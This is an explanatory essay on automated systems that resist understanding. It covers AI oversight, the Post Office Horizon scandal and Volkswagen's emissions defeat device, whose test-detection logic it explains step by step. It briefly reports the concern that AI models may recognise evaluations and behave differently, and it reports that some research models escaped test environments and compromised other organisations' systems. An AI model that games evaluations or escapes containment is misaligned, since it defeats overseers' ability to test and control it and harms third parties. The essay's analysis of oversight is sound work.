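# Automated systems that resist understanding: secrecy, complacency and the case for inspection

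## What makes a system hard to understand, and why it may matter

An automated system is opaque to a person who cannot see how it works, or who can see but cannot follow it. Most people rely on many such systems, from the software that runs their bank account to the formula behind their credit score. In a June 2026 editorial in *Science*, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, argued that artificial intelligence is making this reliance more dangerous. Without a sustained effort to keep AI intelligible, they wrote, people may come to depend on systems that they "can neither adequately understand nor effectively guide" (quoted in Pettersen, 2026, *When the Creation Becomes Opaque*).

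Horvitz and West's reasons concern where AI is heading, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*. AI systems now help to design and refine other AI systems, so performance can rise through rounds of improvement that no person has followed. AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) exchange messages that may drift away from human language. Agents that stay with one person for months can also build up a detailed model of that person's habits and fears, while the person learns very little about the agent. Horvitz and West wanted enough insight for meaningful oversight, which did not require anybody to understand every parameter. They thought that even partial understanding helps if it catches a risk early. Their article is an editorial and relies more on forecasts than on measurements.

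They also raised what they called a more subtle possibility, that "we will gradually lose interest in understanding and guiding AI". E. M. Forster expressed the same fear in his 1909 story "The Machine Stops", in which people live alone in underground rooms and a single Machine supplies their air, food, music and conversation. Each attendant knows part of the Machine, but none knows the whole. When the music begins to jar and the air turns foul, the inhabitants complain for a while and then get used to it. Eventually the apparatus that does the repairs needs repair itself. A story is not evidence about real machines, but Forster saw that indifference and inability can reinforce each other, because people who stop examining a system lose the skill to do it and then have little reason to try.

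### Four sources of opacity

Jenna Burrell, then at the University of California, Berkeley, divided the causes of opacity into three kinds in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016). One is secrecy, where an owner, supplier or state deliberately withholds how a system works. For example, a lender may reject an application and refuse to tell the applicant how its formula weighs income against debt. The lender's own analysts can read the formula, so how opaque a system is depends on who is trying to understand it.

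Burrell's second cause is lack of expertise. Anyone can read the code of several popular web browsers online, but most of their users wouldn't understand it.

The third kind of opacity, which can be called "inherent opacity", remains even when experts have full access to the system. Burrell traced it to a mismatch between the mathematics of machine learning, which adjusts a great many variables at once, and the scale on which people reason. For example, a phone that sorts photographs by face uses a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. The phone's engineers can print out every weight and still be unable to explain why the phone mistook one cousin for another, although researchers in a field called interpretability are trying to work out how such networks compute their outputs.

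In *Through a Glass, Darkly*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2020) uses nearly the same categories, which he calls proprietary, complex and natural opacity, and gives a remedy for each. A court can order an owner to disclose a secret, and experts can explain a complicated system to a judge. For natural opacity he sees only harder choices: developing new kinds of explanation, accepting that some decisions will go unexplained, or keeping the machine out of the decision.

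Neither scheme covers an office spreadsheet that calculates holiday pay and was built by someone who left years ago. Several people in the office could easily check the formulas, but nobody has, because the totals look right. This is complacency, the failure to inspect a system one could inspect, because it seems to work. A disclosure law does not address it, since nobody is hiding anything.

People who become complacent about overseeing a system can also lose the ability to do it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation makes oversight harder because the people overseeing a machine lose the skills it has taken over. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) applies her point to AI laboratories and adds that there may be too much AI output for humans to review long before any single piece is too hard for an expert. *Measuring AI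 R&D Automation* (2026) lists a similar risk, that researchers who stop doing hands-on work could lose the detailed knowledge of their own systems that they need to spot errors. Both papers describe how skills could be lost, but neither passage shows how quickly this happens or how much practice would prevent it.

### Intellectual debt

Modafinil, sold as Provigil, is a drug that keeps people awake. Its 2007 US label, *Provigil PI*, states that the "precise mechanism(s) through which modafinil promotes wakefulness is unknown". It then lists receptors that modafinil interacts with weakly or hardly at all. So pharmacologists had looked for the mechanism and ruled out some candidates, and regulators had approved the drug without knowing precisely how it works.

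In *Intellectual Debt*, Jonathan Zittrain (2019) uses the term "intellectual debt" for the gap between knowing that something works and knowing why. His model is drug development, in which companies try substances on mice and then on people, keep what works, and leave the explanation for later. Chemists first made modern aspirin in 1897, and Zittrain dates the explanation of how it works to 1995, although John Vane had worked out the central part in 1971. Machine learning, in which a program picks up patterns from examples without anyone writing down the rule, creates such debts in almost any field that has data.

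Zittrain doesn't object to every use of a system that nobody can explain. He thinks it would be pedantic to refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knows how it works, and he is happy to let a machine invent pizza toppings without an explanation. He worries about what happens as these unexplained systems accumulate, because each has gaps in odd places that nobody can predict. Students at MIT changed the pixels of a cat photograph too slightly for a person to notice, and Google's image classifier labelled it guacamole with complete confidence.

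The debts also compound when systems interact. The number of possible drug interactions grows much faster than the number of drugs. Ten drugs make 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more; twenty make 190 pairs and over a million combinations. No company can run that many trials, so doctors discover many interactions only after patients have started taking the drugs together. With software, the output of one system becomes the input of the next, and Zittrain gives the example of a used book.

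In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen looked up a textbook on fly genetics on Amazon. The cheapest copy cost about $1.7 million and the next one $2.1 million. After watching the prices for a few days, he worked out that one seller set its price at 99.83% of the other's, while the other set its price at 127.059% of the first's. Multiplying the two figures gives 1.268, so each round of adjustment raised both prices by about 27%. At that rate, a copy priced at $100 would pass $1.7 million after 41 rounds. Each rule makes commercial sense by itself, and testing either one alone would not have revealed the problem.

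The story is an imperfect example of Zittrain's point. The sellers' programs probably used no machine learning, and Eisen, an outsider, could diagnose the fault from their outputs because there were only two short rules to recover. If the sellers had been a few hundred trained models, each reacting to the prices of all the others, there might have been no short rule to find. The debt would also have belonged to no one. A bank that patches its old software badly is responsible for the resulting problems, but problems that arise between systems may be no one's responsibility.

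The drug comparison has its limits too. A molecule does not change after approval, but a software supplier may update its product every week. Many people try to fool spam filters, a problem that drugs like modafinil don't face. Medicine also manages what it doesn't know through trials, warnings, reports of side effects and a label stating that the drug's mechanism is unknown. Zittrain wants something like that label for machine learning. He proposes a collective balance sheet of the places where society relies on unexplained answers, with academics holding copies of widely used algorithms and data sets in escrow, so that researchers can see which answers most need explaining.

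*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) makes a similar proposal for science. It considers a future in which AI systems verify findings faster than people can take them in, so the share of verified findings that anyone understands keeps falling. It proposes that each paper reporting an AI-found result state whether any human can explain why the result holds, and that explanatory work start with the findings whose failure would do the most harm. It would also let researchers postpone understanding when a faster answer would save many lives, provided they record the decision and open it to review.

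### The argument in steps

The general case against relying on opaque systems can be set out in four premises.

1. Tests cover only some of the conditions that a system will meet in use.
2. Some faults lie outside those conditions, and somebody has to find them, repair them and contest the decisions that they spoil.
3. That takes a person who has access to the system's workings or records, and the competence to follow them.
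4. Opacity removes the access, the competence or both.

An opaque system's faults can keep doing harm with nobody able to stop them, and the harm grows with how much people depend on the system.

A program that takes thirty yes-or-no answers has more than a billion possible inputs, and one that accepts ordinary sentences has practically unlimited inputs, so testing every input is often impractical. Horvitz and West add a difficulty specific to advanced AI. According to TechRadar, they think models may come to recognise when they are being evaluated and give the answers evaluators expect. Test results would then be a poor guide to how the models behave in real use.

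The second premise doesn't specify how many faults remain or how serious they are, and a defender of well-tested but unexplained systems will naturally start with that gap. If a system has worked for years in the conditions its makers tested it for, the remaining faults may do less harm than giving it up would. Whether this is true depends on the facts about each system, so a general argument can't settle it.

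More of the dispute is about the third premise. Black-box testing, which means judging a system by its outputs for chosen inputs, can find many faults. Eisen never saw the sellers' code, and doctors detect side effects by counting patients, even when nobody can explain the drug. So finding a fault does not always take inspection, an examination of the workings or records themselves. Repairing a fault without inspection is harder. An owner can withdraw a faulty system without understanding it, but loses its benefits and cannot be sure that the replacement lacks the same fault. Contesting a decision is harder still. A woman whom a system has refused a benefit gains little from learning that it is right 97% of the time. She needs to know what it did with her data, which requires somebody to open the records. The premise is therefore strongest for a person affected by a single decision and weakest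 for a researcher who can compare thousands of outputs.

Complacency does not quite fit the fourth premise. Complacent people have access and competence, at least at first, but don't use them. To cover complacency, the third premise must also include a reason to look, such as a duty, a deadline or a complaint that somebody takes seriously.

### Who has to understand

"People should understand the systems they rely on" can mean at least four things, and arguments about opacity often slide from one to another.

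By the strictest standard, a system is understandable only if every person it affects can follow it. A housing office that ranks applicants with a published points table meets this standard, but almost no modern software could. A looser standard requires only that experts understand the system. Lift passengers, for example, don't need to know how a lift works as long as its engineers do. No single engineer understands the whole of a very large system, so "experts" has to mean a group whose combined knowledge covers it. The weakness of this looser standard is that the experts usually work for the system's owner.

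A third standard is therefore that independent experts understand the system, meaning people with the necessary skill and access and no stake in the answer. In *Who checks what AI can do?* (*Science*, 2026), the computer scientist Thorsten Holz argues that the most powerful AI systems fail this standard. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently disclosed that some of their research models had got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies for reporting this but objects that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what had happened.

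Under the last standard, nobody understands the system and good results are enough. People accept this for modafinil, and they accepted it for AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with strategies its own programmers could not explain. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) raises the possibility that it is useful to know when an advanced AI system can't be understood. It also asks how anyone could be confident that the existing understanding of a system is sufficient, and raises the same doubt about the controls around it. A company that knows it is working to this standard can at least plan for surprises, which puts it in a better position than a company that wrongly believes its experts understand the system.

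Horvitz and West's "enough insight for oversight" seems to belong among the expert standards. Pettersen, writing about their editorial, makes it more specific by listing questions that people should be able to ask those in charge of a system: what information an assessment rests on, what the designers built the system to optimise, how uncertain the answer is, and who is responsible if it does harm. Answering much of this depends more on documents and records than on reading the weights, so inherent opacity is a poor excuse for not answering.

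### Three kinds of harm

The right standard also depends on what can go wrong. Chesterman separates three harms that opacity can do to decisions.

Opacity can lead to worse decisions. People take more care when they expect scrutiny, and scrutiny reveals mistakes that they can then correct. Opacity weakens both effects. Because this objection is about results, good results are enough to answer it. Chesterman accepts this for medicine, where a treatment that does well in properly run trials can go on sale before anyone knows how it works.

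Opacity can also hide impermissible decisions, which rest on legally forbidden grounds such as race or sex. Good results do not justify such decisions. Chesterman writes that nobody would tolerate a judge who gave people of one race longer prison sentences, even if a statistical model recommended them, and that nobody should accept this from a machine. Black-box testing can show that two groups fare differently, but it may not show why, and whether the difference is lawful can depend on the reason.

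Finally, opacity can make a decision illegitimate where the process matters as much as the answer. Judges give reasons, and higher courts look for errors in those reasons. A criminal sentence without reasons is defective even if a wise judge would have chosen the same one. Testing the system, however thoroughly, does not fix this because the defendant still has no explanation.

The third harm is the most open to challenge. Juries send people to prison without giving reasons, as Chesterman notes, and courts accept this. A defender of unexplained systems could ask why a machine with a known error rate deserves less trust than a jury with an unknown one. A partial reply is that a jury decides limited questions within a procedure that produces many reasons others can check. Consent also matters. A patient who takes a drug whose workings are unexplained has heard about the risks and can refuse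 it, but a defendant usually can't refuse a risk score.

### The case for secrecy, and Kerckhoffs's reply

Owners have respectable reasons for keeping systems closed. One is that secrecy can protect the reward for invention. A patent protects it by giving an inventor a monopoly for about twenty years in exchange for a public description, but many useful things, such as a well-tuned formula or a carefully cleaned data set, are hard to patent and easy to copy. If the law forced firms to publish these, rivals could use them for free, and some firms would not develop them.

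Another reason for secrecy is that people change their behaviour once they know a rule. If a tax office announces that it audits every deduction above £5,000, it will receive many claims for just under that amount. Spam filters and fraud checks face the same problem. This matters less when the rule measures what it should. A borrower who pays every bill on time to raise a credit score has done what the lender wanted. Publishing how a system works can also help attackers, who may find its weak points faster than its owner can fix them.

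The security argument conflicts with a principle that Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born linguist, set out in 1883 for military ciphers. He held that a cipher system must not depend on its own secrecy and should be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Only the key, a short piece of information that users can change at will, needs to stay secret. He reasoned that armies lose equipment and clerks desert, and that an army can replace a key in minutes but cannot replace every cipher machine it owns. Openness also lets outsiders find flaws that a system's designers missed. The US government chose the Advanced Encryption Standard, which now protects much of the world's internet traffic, through a public contest in which cryptographers tried to break one another's entries.

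By Kerckhoffs's principle, a supplier who claims that inspection would ruin a product's security is admitting to a weak design. That is often a fair inference, but Kerckhoffs was writing about ciphers, which have a key that can stay secret when the method is published. A fixed audit threshold has no key, because the rule itself is the secret. The tax office can create something like a key by publishing its method and picking some returns at random. The principle is also hard to apply to a neural network's weights. They are the whole mechanism, they take a long time to replace, and anyone who holds them can search at leisure for inputs that make the network fail. The principle requires that a system be able to survive disclosure, but a supplier can still keep it closed as an extra precaution, or stay quiet about a newly found flaw until hospitals and banks have installed the repair. The principle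 does not address how to reward invention.

Most of these arguments are against publishing a system to the whole world. They are much weaker against showing it to a few independent inspectors bound to confidentiality, as Zittrain's escrow would do, because competitors and tax cheats would learn nothing from the inspection. Such inspection meets the third standard but not the first, so it is of limited use where the public has to be able to check the system for itself.

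## The Post Office's Horizon accounting system

Horizon is the computer system that British post offices have used since 1999. It works as the till and keeps each branch's accounts. Subpostmasters, who run most branches as contractors, not employees, must account to the Post Office for the cash and stock that Horizon shows them holding. For years Horizon sometimes showed cash as missing when none was. The Post Office treated these figures as proof, demanded the money from subpostmasters and prosecuted hundreds of them.

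Horizon grew out of a project to pay welfare benefits by card. The Post Office, the social security department and the computer company ICL planned the project in the 1990s and abandoned it in 1999, according to Fraser's *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019), part of a High Court ruling on the system. The Post Office and ICL then reused the work to automate branch counters. Fujitsu, which already owned part of ICL, later absorbed it and continued to run Horizon under contract, so the Post Office depended on a supplier to explain how its own accounting system worked.

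### What a subpostmaster could see

Horizon's accounting is mostly addition and subtraction. Suppose a branch starts a four- or five-week trading period with £5,000 in cash. Over the period it takes in £3,000 and pays out £2,000, so Horizon calculates that it should hold £6,000. If the subpostmaster counts only £5,600, there is a shortfall of £400. The screen shows the same figure whether an assistant stole the money, an assistant gave a customer too much change, or Horizon recorded a payment wrongly.

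To find out which had happened, the subpostmaster could print a log of the branch's transactions, but the log was hard to use. One busy day's transactions would fill a till roll as long as a courtroom, and the logs were available for only 42 days at first and 60 days later, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Summary of the Horizon Issues Judgment*, an unsigned briefing among the public inquiry's documents. The logs also didn't show which keys people had pressed. Only the audit data held by Fujitsu showed that, and the Post Office could request this data but the subpostmaster could not.

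Horizon had no way to record a dispute. A subpostmaster who thought a figure was wrong had to phone a helpline, and the figure stayed in the accounts in the meantime, even when both sides knew it was wrong.

### How £8,000 became £32,000

On 8 October 2015 the subpostmaster at Dalmellington, in south-west Scotland, moved £8,000 in cash to a small "outreach" branch that she ran part-time in nearby Bellsbank. She recorded the money leaving Dalmellington once. When she recorded its arrival at Bellsbank, the delivery screen stayed up after she pressed Enter, so she pressed the key three more times. Horizon recorded four deliveries of £8,000 within 22 seconds.

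Readers can work out the effect from the entries in the Post Office's *CWU and alleged Horizon Errors* (2025), a confidential draft report from late 2015 that the public inquiry later published. The branch was already £49.83 short for an unrelated reason.

| | Cash in the branch | Cash according to Horizon | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the transfer | £955.15 | £1,004.98 | £49.83 |
| After the first Enter | £8,955.15 | £9,004.98 | £49.83 |
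| After the second | £8,955.15 | £17,004.98 | £8,049.83 |
| After the third | £8,955.15 | £25,004.98 | £16,049.83 |
| After the fourth | £8,955.15 | £33,004.98 | £24,049.83 |

Double-entry bookkeeping did not catch the error. It records every transaction in two places, so a mistake in one entry shows up as a mismatch with the other. Horizon had duplicated the whole transaction, so each false delivery had its own matching entry and the Bellsbank books balanced. Finding the error required counting the cash or comparing Bellsbank's records with Dalmellington's, and Horizon did not compare accounts across branches.

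That morning, several hours before the error, the subpostmaster had logged on at Bellsbank and declared her cash, and the system had later logged her off for inactivity. In Williams's *The Dalmellington Error in Horizon* (2016), an email chain involving a Post Office lawyer, a Fujitsu manager explains that the forced log-off during the opening checks left the software in the wrong state. The next cash delivery started in that state and could not finish properly, so each press of Enter repeated its last step, which was to record the money and print receipts.

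The subpostmaster noticed at once. She printed a balance and a transaction log within five minutes and rang the Post Office helpline. The helpline told her that this looked like a system fault and sent her to the IT helpdesk, which sent her back to the helpline. She also contacted her union, and its representative began emailing managers. The Post Office's finance centre suggested that she cancel the three false entries with three fictitious ones, by recording three transfers of £8,000 out of Bellsbank without recording their arrival anywhere. She was uncomfortable with that and waited for an official correction, which came on 27 October, 19 days after the fault.

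Fujitsu's engineers could see much more. The company's internal record of the fault, *Peak Incident Management System Report* (2015), shows that the case reached Anne Chambers, a support engineer, on the afternoon of 13 October. Within two hours she had found the four presses of Enter in the data and written, "This should not be possible." By 15 October she had reproduced the fault on a test system, and the next day a colleague had a working repair. The repair changed one file and took one person two days to develop and test. Fujitsu installed it in branches in January 2016.

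The company then searched its archives and found 112 possible cases going back to February 2010, when Horizon Online was new. Fraser noted that more than 90 had happened before 2015, and none of those had led to a call to Fujitsu's software support team. Subpostmasters or the Post Office had corrected 108 of the 112 at the time. The Post Office later said that two of the other four were not examples of this fault, and Fraser found no subpostmaster who had had to pay for it in the end.

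The Post Office's checks caught this error. Its finance staff compared the cash leaving one branch with the cash arriving at another, and its expert witness argued that this would catch such errors whatever their cause. Checking outputs in this way can make up for not understanding a fault, but it needs a second, independent record, and a false entry for a counter sale might not have one. The checks could also be slow. By the Post Office's own account, finance staff usually contacted a branch within two weeks but could take about five, as long as a trading period.

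The draft report treated the case mainly as a user's mistake. It said that the four entries were "highly visible" and that Horizon had captured all of them accurately. It also said the issue was "not a technical one", although the same sentence proposed a change to the code. The subpostmaster had seen the entries, but she could not tell from four receipts why there were four. The Post Office's barrister suggested to a witness that an outsider couldn't tell this fault from somebody recording a delivery twice by accident. The Post Office offered this as a point in its favour, but Fraser thought it helped the subpostmasters, because it is easy to blame the user for a software fault that looks exactly like human error.

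### The error log and the hidden access

Fujitsu kept a Known Error Log, which listed faults and how support staff should deal with them. After the Dalmellington case, Wicks (2015), a Fujitsu manager, asked Chambers in *Outreach rems* to write an entry on how to avoid the problem. Subpostmasters with outreach branches could have used the advice, but they had no access to the log.

The Post Office did not tell branches either. The union emailed its members a warning, and the draft report complained that the union's communications served subpostmasters poorly. In an August 2016 email included in Greenhow and McCormack's *Phone Call from Mark* (2016), the campaigner Tim McCormack called the refusal to warn branches one of the most important points in the affair. He compared it with the case of Seema Misra, a subpostmaster imprisoned in 2010. By his account, her judge had remarked that if the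 computer had caused the shortfall, she should have noticed. McCormack thought that unreasonable when the Post Office knew of such faults and did not tell people what to look for. The Court of Appeal quashed Misra's conviction in 2021.

The Post Office also denied for years that anyone outside a branch could change its accounts, although Fujitsu's staff could insert, alter and delete transactions without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's summary of the judgment reports that this happened perhaps once a day over the life of the system. That figure is an estimate, because Fujitsu kept no logs of such access before 2009, and until 2015 its logs recorded only who had logged on and off.

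Most of these remote interventions may have been honest repairs, but they still undermined the reasoning behind many prosecutions, that branch staff must have caused any loss because the accounts contained only what they had entered. Subpostmasters who didn't know about remote access could not raise this objection, and those who suspected it had no record to cite.

### What the High Court found

In 2016 about 555 subpostmasters, led by Alan Bates, began a group action against the Post Office. The part of the case about Horizon itself went to trial in 2019. Partway through, the Post Office asked the judge to step down and stop the trial, and he refused. His *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019), published on 16 December, answered 15 agreed questions about the system.

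The central finding was that software faults could cause, and had caused, false shortfalls in branch accounts. Fraser judged the three versions of Horizon separately. The first, in use until 2010, "was not remotely robust". Its replacement, Horizon Online, was slightly more robust but did not justify the confidence the Post Office routinely expressed in it. He thought the version introduced in 2017 was far better, and even the claimants' expert called it relatively robust. A separate appendix, Fraser's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019), lists the faults and the years in which they affected branches.

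Fraser found the Post Office obstructive over disclosure. It first denied that the Known Error Log existed, then argued that the log was irrelevant, and finally argued that the log belonged to Fujitsu and so was outside the Post Office's control. It also handed over 218,000 error records only two weeks before the experts' reports were due. The claimants struggled to see these records even with lawyers, an IT expert and a court order, and a subpostmaster defending a criminal charge alone had much less chance of seeing them.

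Defenders of many other systems use a version of the Post Office's argument about robustness. Horizon handled about 6 million transactions a day, or more than 10 billion over the years in question, so the 112 Dalmellington cases amount to about one in 100 million. By that measure Horizon was extremely accurate, but the measure is little help in deciding whether a particular subpostmaster was guilty. Even a fault that rare occurs about 20 times a year at this volume, and other faults add to the total. The Post Office investigated branches because they had shortfalls, so it was looking where rare errors would collect. A court needed to know how often an unexplained shortfall came from a fault and how often from theft, which cannot be worked out from a general accuracy rate.

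### The presumption that computers work

English courts presume that a mechanical device was working properly at the relevant time unless there is evidence that it was not. They developed the rule for devices such as speedometers and traffic lights and later applied it to computers. The rule saves a great deal of time, because without it every speeding case might need an engineer to testify.

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal case to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. In 1997 the Law Commission, the body that advises on reforming the law, recommended abolishing the section. It considered the requirement burdensome and thought that most computer errors were either immediately detectable or caused by incorrect data entry. Parliament repealed the section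 in 1999 without replacing it, so the ordinary presumption that machines work properly applied to computers too. The repeal took effect in April 2000, while the Post Office was still installing Horizon.

The Dalmellington fault fits neither of the Law Commission's categories. The data entered were correct, since £8,000 had arrived. The error went unrecognised as a software fault for more than five years because it looked like bad data entry.

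Under the presumption that Horizon was working properly, the Post Office still had to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, but a defendant who blamed Horizon first had to produce some evidence that it had gone wrong. That evidence was in the error log and the audit data. In many of these cases in England and Wales, the Post Office was both the prosecutor and the organisation that claimed to have lost the money, and it controlled the defendant's access to the records. Defendants could ask for disclosure, but it was hard to ask for the error log without knowing it existed.

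Restoring the old rule would not have been enough. It could have led to little more than a routine certificate that the computer was working. Before October 2015, a Fujitsu manager could have signed an incorrect certificate for Horizon Online in good faith, because nobody at the company had recognised the Dalmellington fault. Defendants would have benefited more from a duty to hand over error logs, audit data and records of remote changes whenever a system's reliability was in question. That duty need not apply to every text message or breath test, but someone would have to decide which evidence it covered.

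In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice issued a call for evidence on whether to change the presumption in criminal cases. The presumption still applied when the call closed in April.

### What the public inquiry has found so far

The government set up a public inquiry under a retired judge, Sir Wyn Williams. The first volume of its report, Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), appeared in July and deals mainly with harm and compensation, but its introduction also covers who knew about Horizon's faults. Williams found that some Fujitsu employees discovered before the launch that Horizon could produce false losses and gains. A number of senior and junior Post Office employees knew this about the first version, or at the very least should have known. The Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

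The phrase "knew or should have known" covers both people who lied and people who never asked. The later volumes, which will set out who knew what and when, have not yet appeared. Rowe's *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* reports that in July the chairman was "still some months away" from publishing them. By then the police had interviewed 12 of the 15 suspects under caution and were preparing files for prosecutors.

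The first volume is much more definite about the harm, finding that many hundreds of people were wrongly convicted and many thousands wrongly held responsible for losses that did not exist. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reported that at least 59 people contemplated suicide, and that the inquiry saw a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them. One was Martin Griffiths, whom the Post Office had accused of stealing £100,000 from his branch in Cheshire. He died in 2013, aged 59, according to the NZ Herald's *Inquiry reveals Post Office scandal drove 13 people to suicide*.

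By about October 2025, the compensation schemes had paid more than £1.2 billion to 9,100 people, according to the Post Office's chairman, Railton, in *We apologise unreservedly*. The average was about £130,000, although awards vary widely. The inquiry asked ministers to define the "full and fair" redress they had promised, and suggested that claimants should receive what a civil court would award them, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Government response to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry report (volume 1)* (2025). The Post Office and the department have since agreed a definition.

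### Opaque software or an unwilling institution

The software's opacity seems a poor explanation for all this, because Fujitsu's engineers could follow the code when they had a reason to. They reproduced the Dalmellington fault in two days. Horizon was large. Fujitsu once described it as Europe's largest non-military IT contract, and its documentation ran to more than 100,000 documents. But the Post Office's expert thought it probably no more complex than the big banks' systems, and its calculations were simple.

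Another fault points more strongly towards the institution. In late 2010 Horizon Online left some stray records behind, and a year later these put old figures into the opening balances of a few branches. One branch appeared to have lost £9,799.88 and another to have gained £3,100. The two branches with the largest discrepancies told the Post Office. The Post Office could see the effect in its own ledgers and wrote the sums off, but it did not ask Fujitsu to investigate. The same false figures returned a year later. This time one branch's complaint reached Fujitsu, on 25 February 2013, and engineers found the cause within three days. This account comes from a Fujitsu engineer, and Fraser thought it "somewhat disingenuous" of him to blame others for the delay.

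The Post Office did look into at least one fault in Horizon. When its chief executive, Paula Vennells, read McCormack's blog post about Dalmellington in July 2016, she asked for a report that addressed his points in order. She was worried that the Post Office and its suppliers seemed "very lax at handling £24k". The company's top lawyer replied that they were on top of it and that McCormack regularly wrote in unpleasant terms. Fujitsu then supplied a clear explanation of the fault and its repair, but the Post Office kept it to itself. If the inquiry is right that some employees already knew Horizon could show losses that had not occurred, their failing was worse than complacency.

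The evidence therefore supports the institutional explanation better than the technical one. Horizon was opaque to subpostmasters mostly because the Post Office and Fujitsu kept its records from them. An honest Post Office with the same software could have investigated complaints, warned branches and stopped prosecuting on Horizon's figures alone. Simpler software would probably have had fewer faults, but it would not have made the Post Office admit the rest.

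Access to the system matters just as much under the institutional explanation, because subpostmasters needed it most when they could not trust the Post Office to look on their behalf. The error log alone would not always have protected them. It had no entry for the Dalmellington fault until October 2015, so a subpostmaster who encountered the same fault in 2011 could have read the whole log and found no mention of it. She would have needed the audit data from her own branch and an independent engineer with permission to test the software.

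## Hidden code in Volkswagen's cars and Newag's trains

Horizon's false shortfalls came from programming mistakes, but Volkswagen's diesel cars polluted more on the road than in the laboratory because their engine software was designed to make them do so, as the company admitted in September 2015. In Poland, the security research group Dragon Sector says that the train manufacturer Newag hid code in its trains that stopped them from running after rival workshops had serviced them. Newag denies this and is suing the researchers. Both cases concern machines whose behaviour depends, or allegedly depends, on who is examining or servicing them. People can learn much less about such machines from ordinary testing.

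### How the engine software recognised a test

Regulators measure a new car's exhaust on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stands still. A driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds. The main American pattern, the FTP-75, lasts 1,877 seconds, covers 17.77 km and averages 34 km/h. Regulators publish these patterns so that any laboratory can repeat a test fairly, but manufacturers therefore also know exactly how a car will move during the test.

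American law defines a "defeat device" as anything that makes emission controls less effective in normal driving, with a few exceptions such as protecting the engine from damage. Such devices existed before 2015. In the early 1990s, laboratories tested cars with the air conditioning off, and General Motors set its Cadillacs to burn a richer, dirtier fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on. The company paid an $11 million fine.

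Volkswagen's defeat device was in the engine control unit, the computer that reads an engine's sensors and controls its fuel and air. Bosch made the unit and wrote its code, and Volkswagen filled in the numerical settings for each model. In 2017, Contag, Li and colleagues reconstructed the device's logic in *How They Did It*, using Bosch's technical documents and the firmware, the program stored in the unit.

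1. When the engine started, the software checked the temperature of the coolant, fuel and oil, and the air pressure. The limits in one version were very wide. Any temperature from −50 to 140 °C would do, as would any pressure above 795 hectopascals, which is about the pressure at 2,000 metres. Nearly every journey therefore began in test mode.
2. The software timed the drive from the moment the car first passed a set speed, and kept track of the distance covered.
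3. For each of several official tests, it held two curves, giving the shortest and longest distance that a car following that test could have covered at any given moment.
4. If the car's distance fell outside a pair of curves, the software ruled out that test for the rest of the journey.
5. Once it had ruled out every test on its list, it switched the engine to road mode.

For example, a driver who covers 18 km in the first ten minutes on a motorway has gone further than the FTP-75 test cycle does in half an hour. A car on the rollers follows the cycle closely, so it stays in test mode to the end.

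The method did not have to be accurate. If the software classified a slow trip to the shops as a test, the car ran cleanly for a few kilometres. Only the opposite error, classifying a test as a real journey, could expose the company, and the wide limits made that unlikely.

Volkswagen's list of tests grew from none in 2005 to five in 2007, seven in 2009 and eventually ten. Some of the later curves were so loose that one pair fitted ten official tests, and many ordinary drives must have fitted them too. Some firmware therefore also checked the steering wheel. If the driver turned it more than 20 degrees from straight ahead for over a second, the software ruled out the tests with loose curves, because a car being tested on rollers doesn't need steering. Contag and colleagues found this check in Passat firmware apparently released in December 2014, when California's regulator was already investigating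 the company's emissions.

### What changed on the road

The main pollutants at issue were nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. An engine produces less of them if it feeds some of its exhaust back into the cylinders, but this makes more soot, which clogs the particulate filter. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general that Contag and colleagues cite, Volkswagen's filter would last only 50,000 miles in normal use, although the rules required 120,000. Volkswagen could make the filter last longer by recirculating less exhaust on the road, but the cars would then emit more nitrogen oxides. Some larger engines instead clean the exhaust by injecting urea into it, and several of these reportedly injected less outside a test.

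In documents from 2005, the result of the test check affected only one or two parts of the engine control system, but by 2009 it affected as many as ten. Bosch's documents called the check a "customer-specific acoustic condition", which suggests engine noise. The diagram that Contag and colleagues reproduce comes from page 3,102 of an 8,771-page document, so a regulator given the whole file could easily have missed it.

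### Why repeating the official test could not help

Suppose an inspector initially thinks that one car model in ten has software to cheat the emissions test. A clean model passes the test, and so does a dirty model with Volkswagen's software. A pass is equally likely either way, so even a hundred passes would leave the inspector's estimate at one in ten. Better instruments would only measure the clean exhaust produced during the test more precisely. Horvitz and West foresee the same problem with AI models that can detect when they are being evaluated.

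The solution was to test the cars in conditions that the software did not treat as a test. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, hired engineers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars this way: a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. The engineers drove the cars on set routes in California with portable measuring equipment on board, and took one of them nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State, according to the ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* They also had two of the cars tested on rollers at the California regulator's laboratory. The award for the project was about $69,000, little more than a third of what the engineers had proposed, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

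On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The limit was 0.07 grams per mile, so the worse car emitted roughly 1 to 2.5 grams per mile. Both Volkswagens had met the limit in the laboratory. The BMW generally met it on the road too, which made it hard to attribute the Volkswagens' excess emissions to the equipment or the routes.

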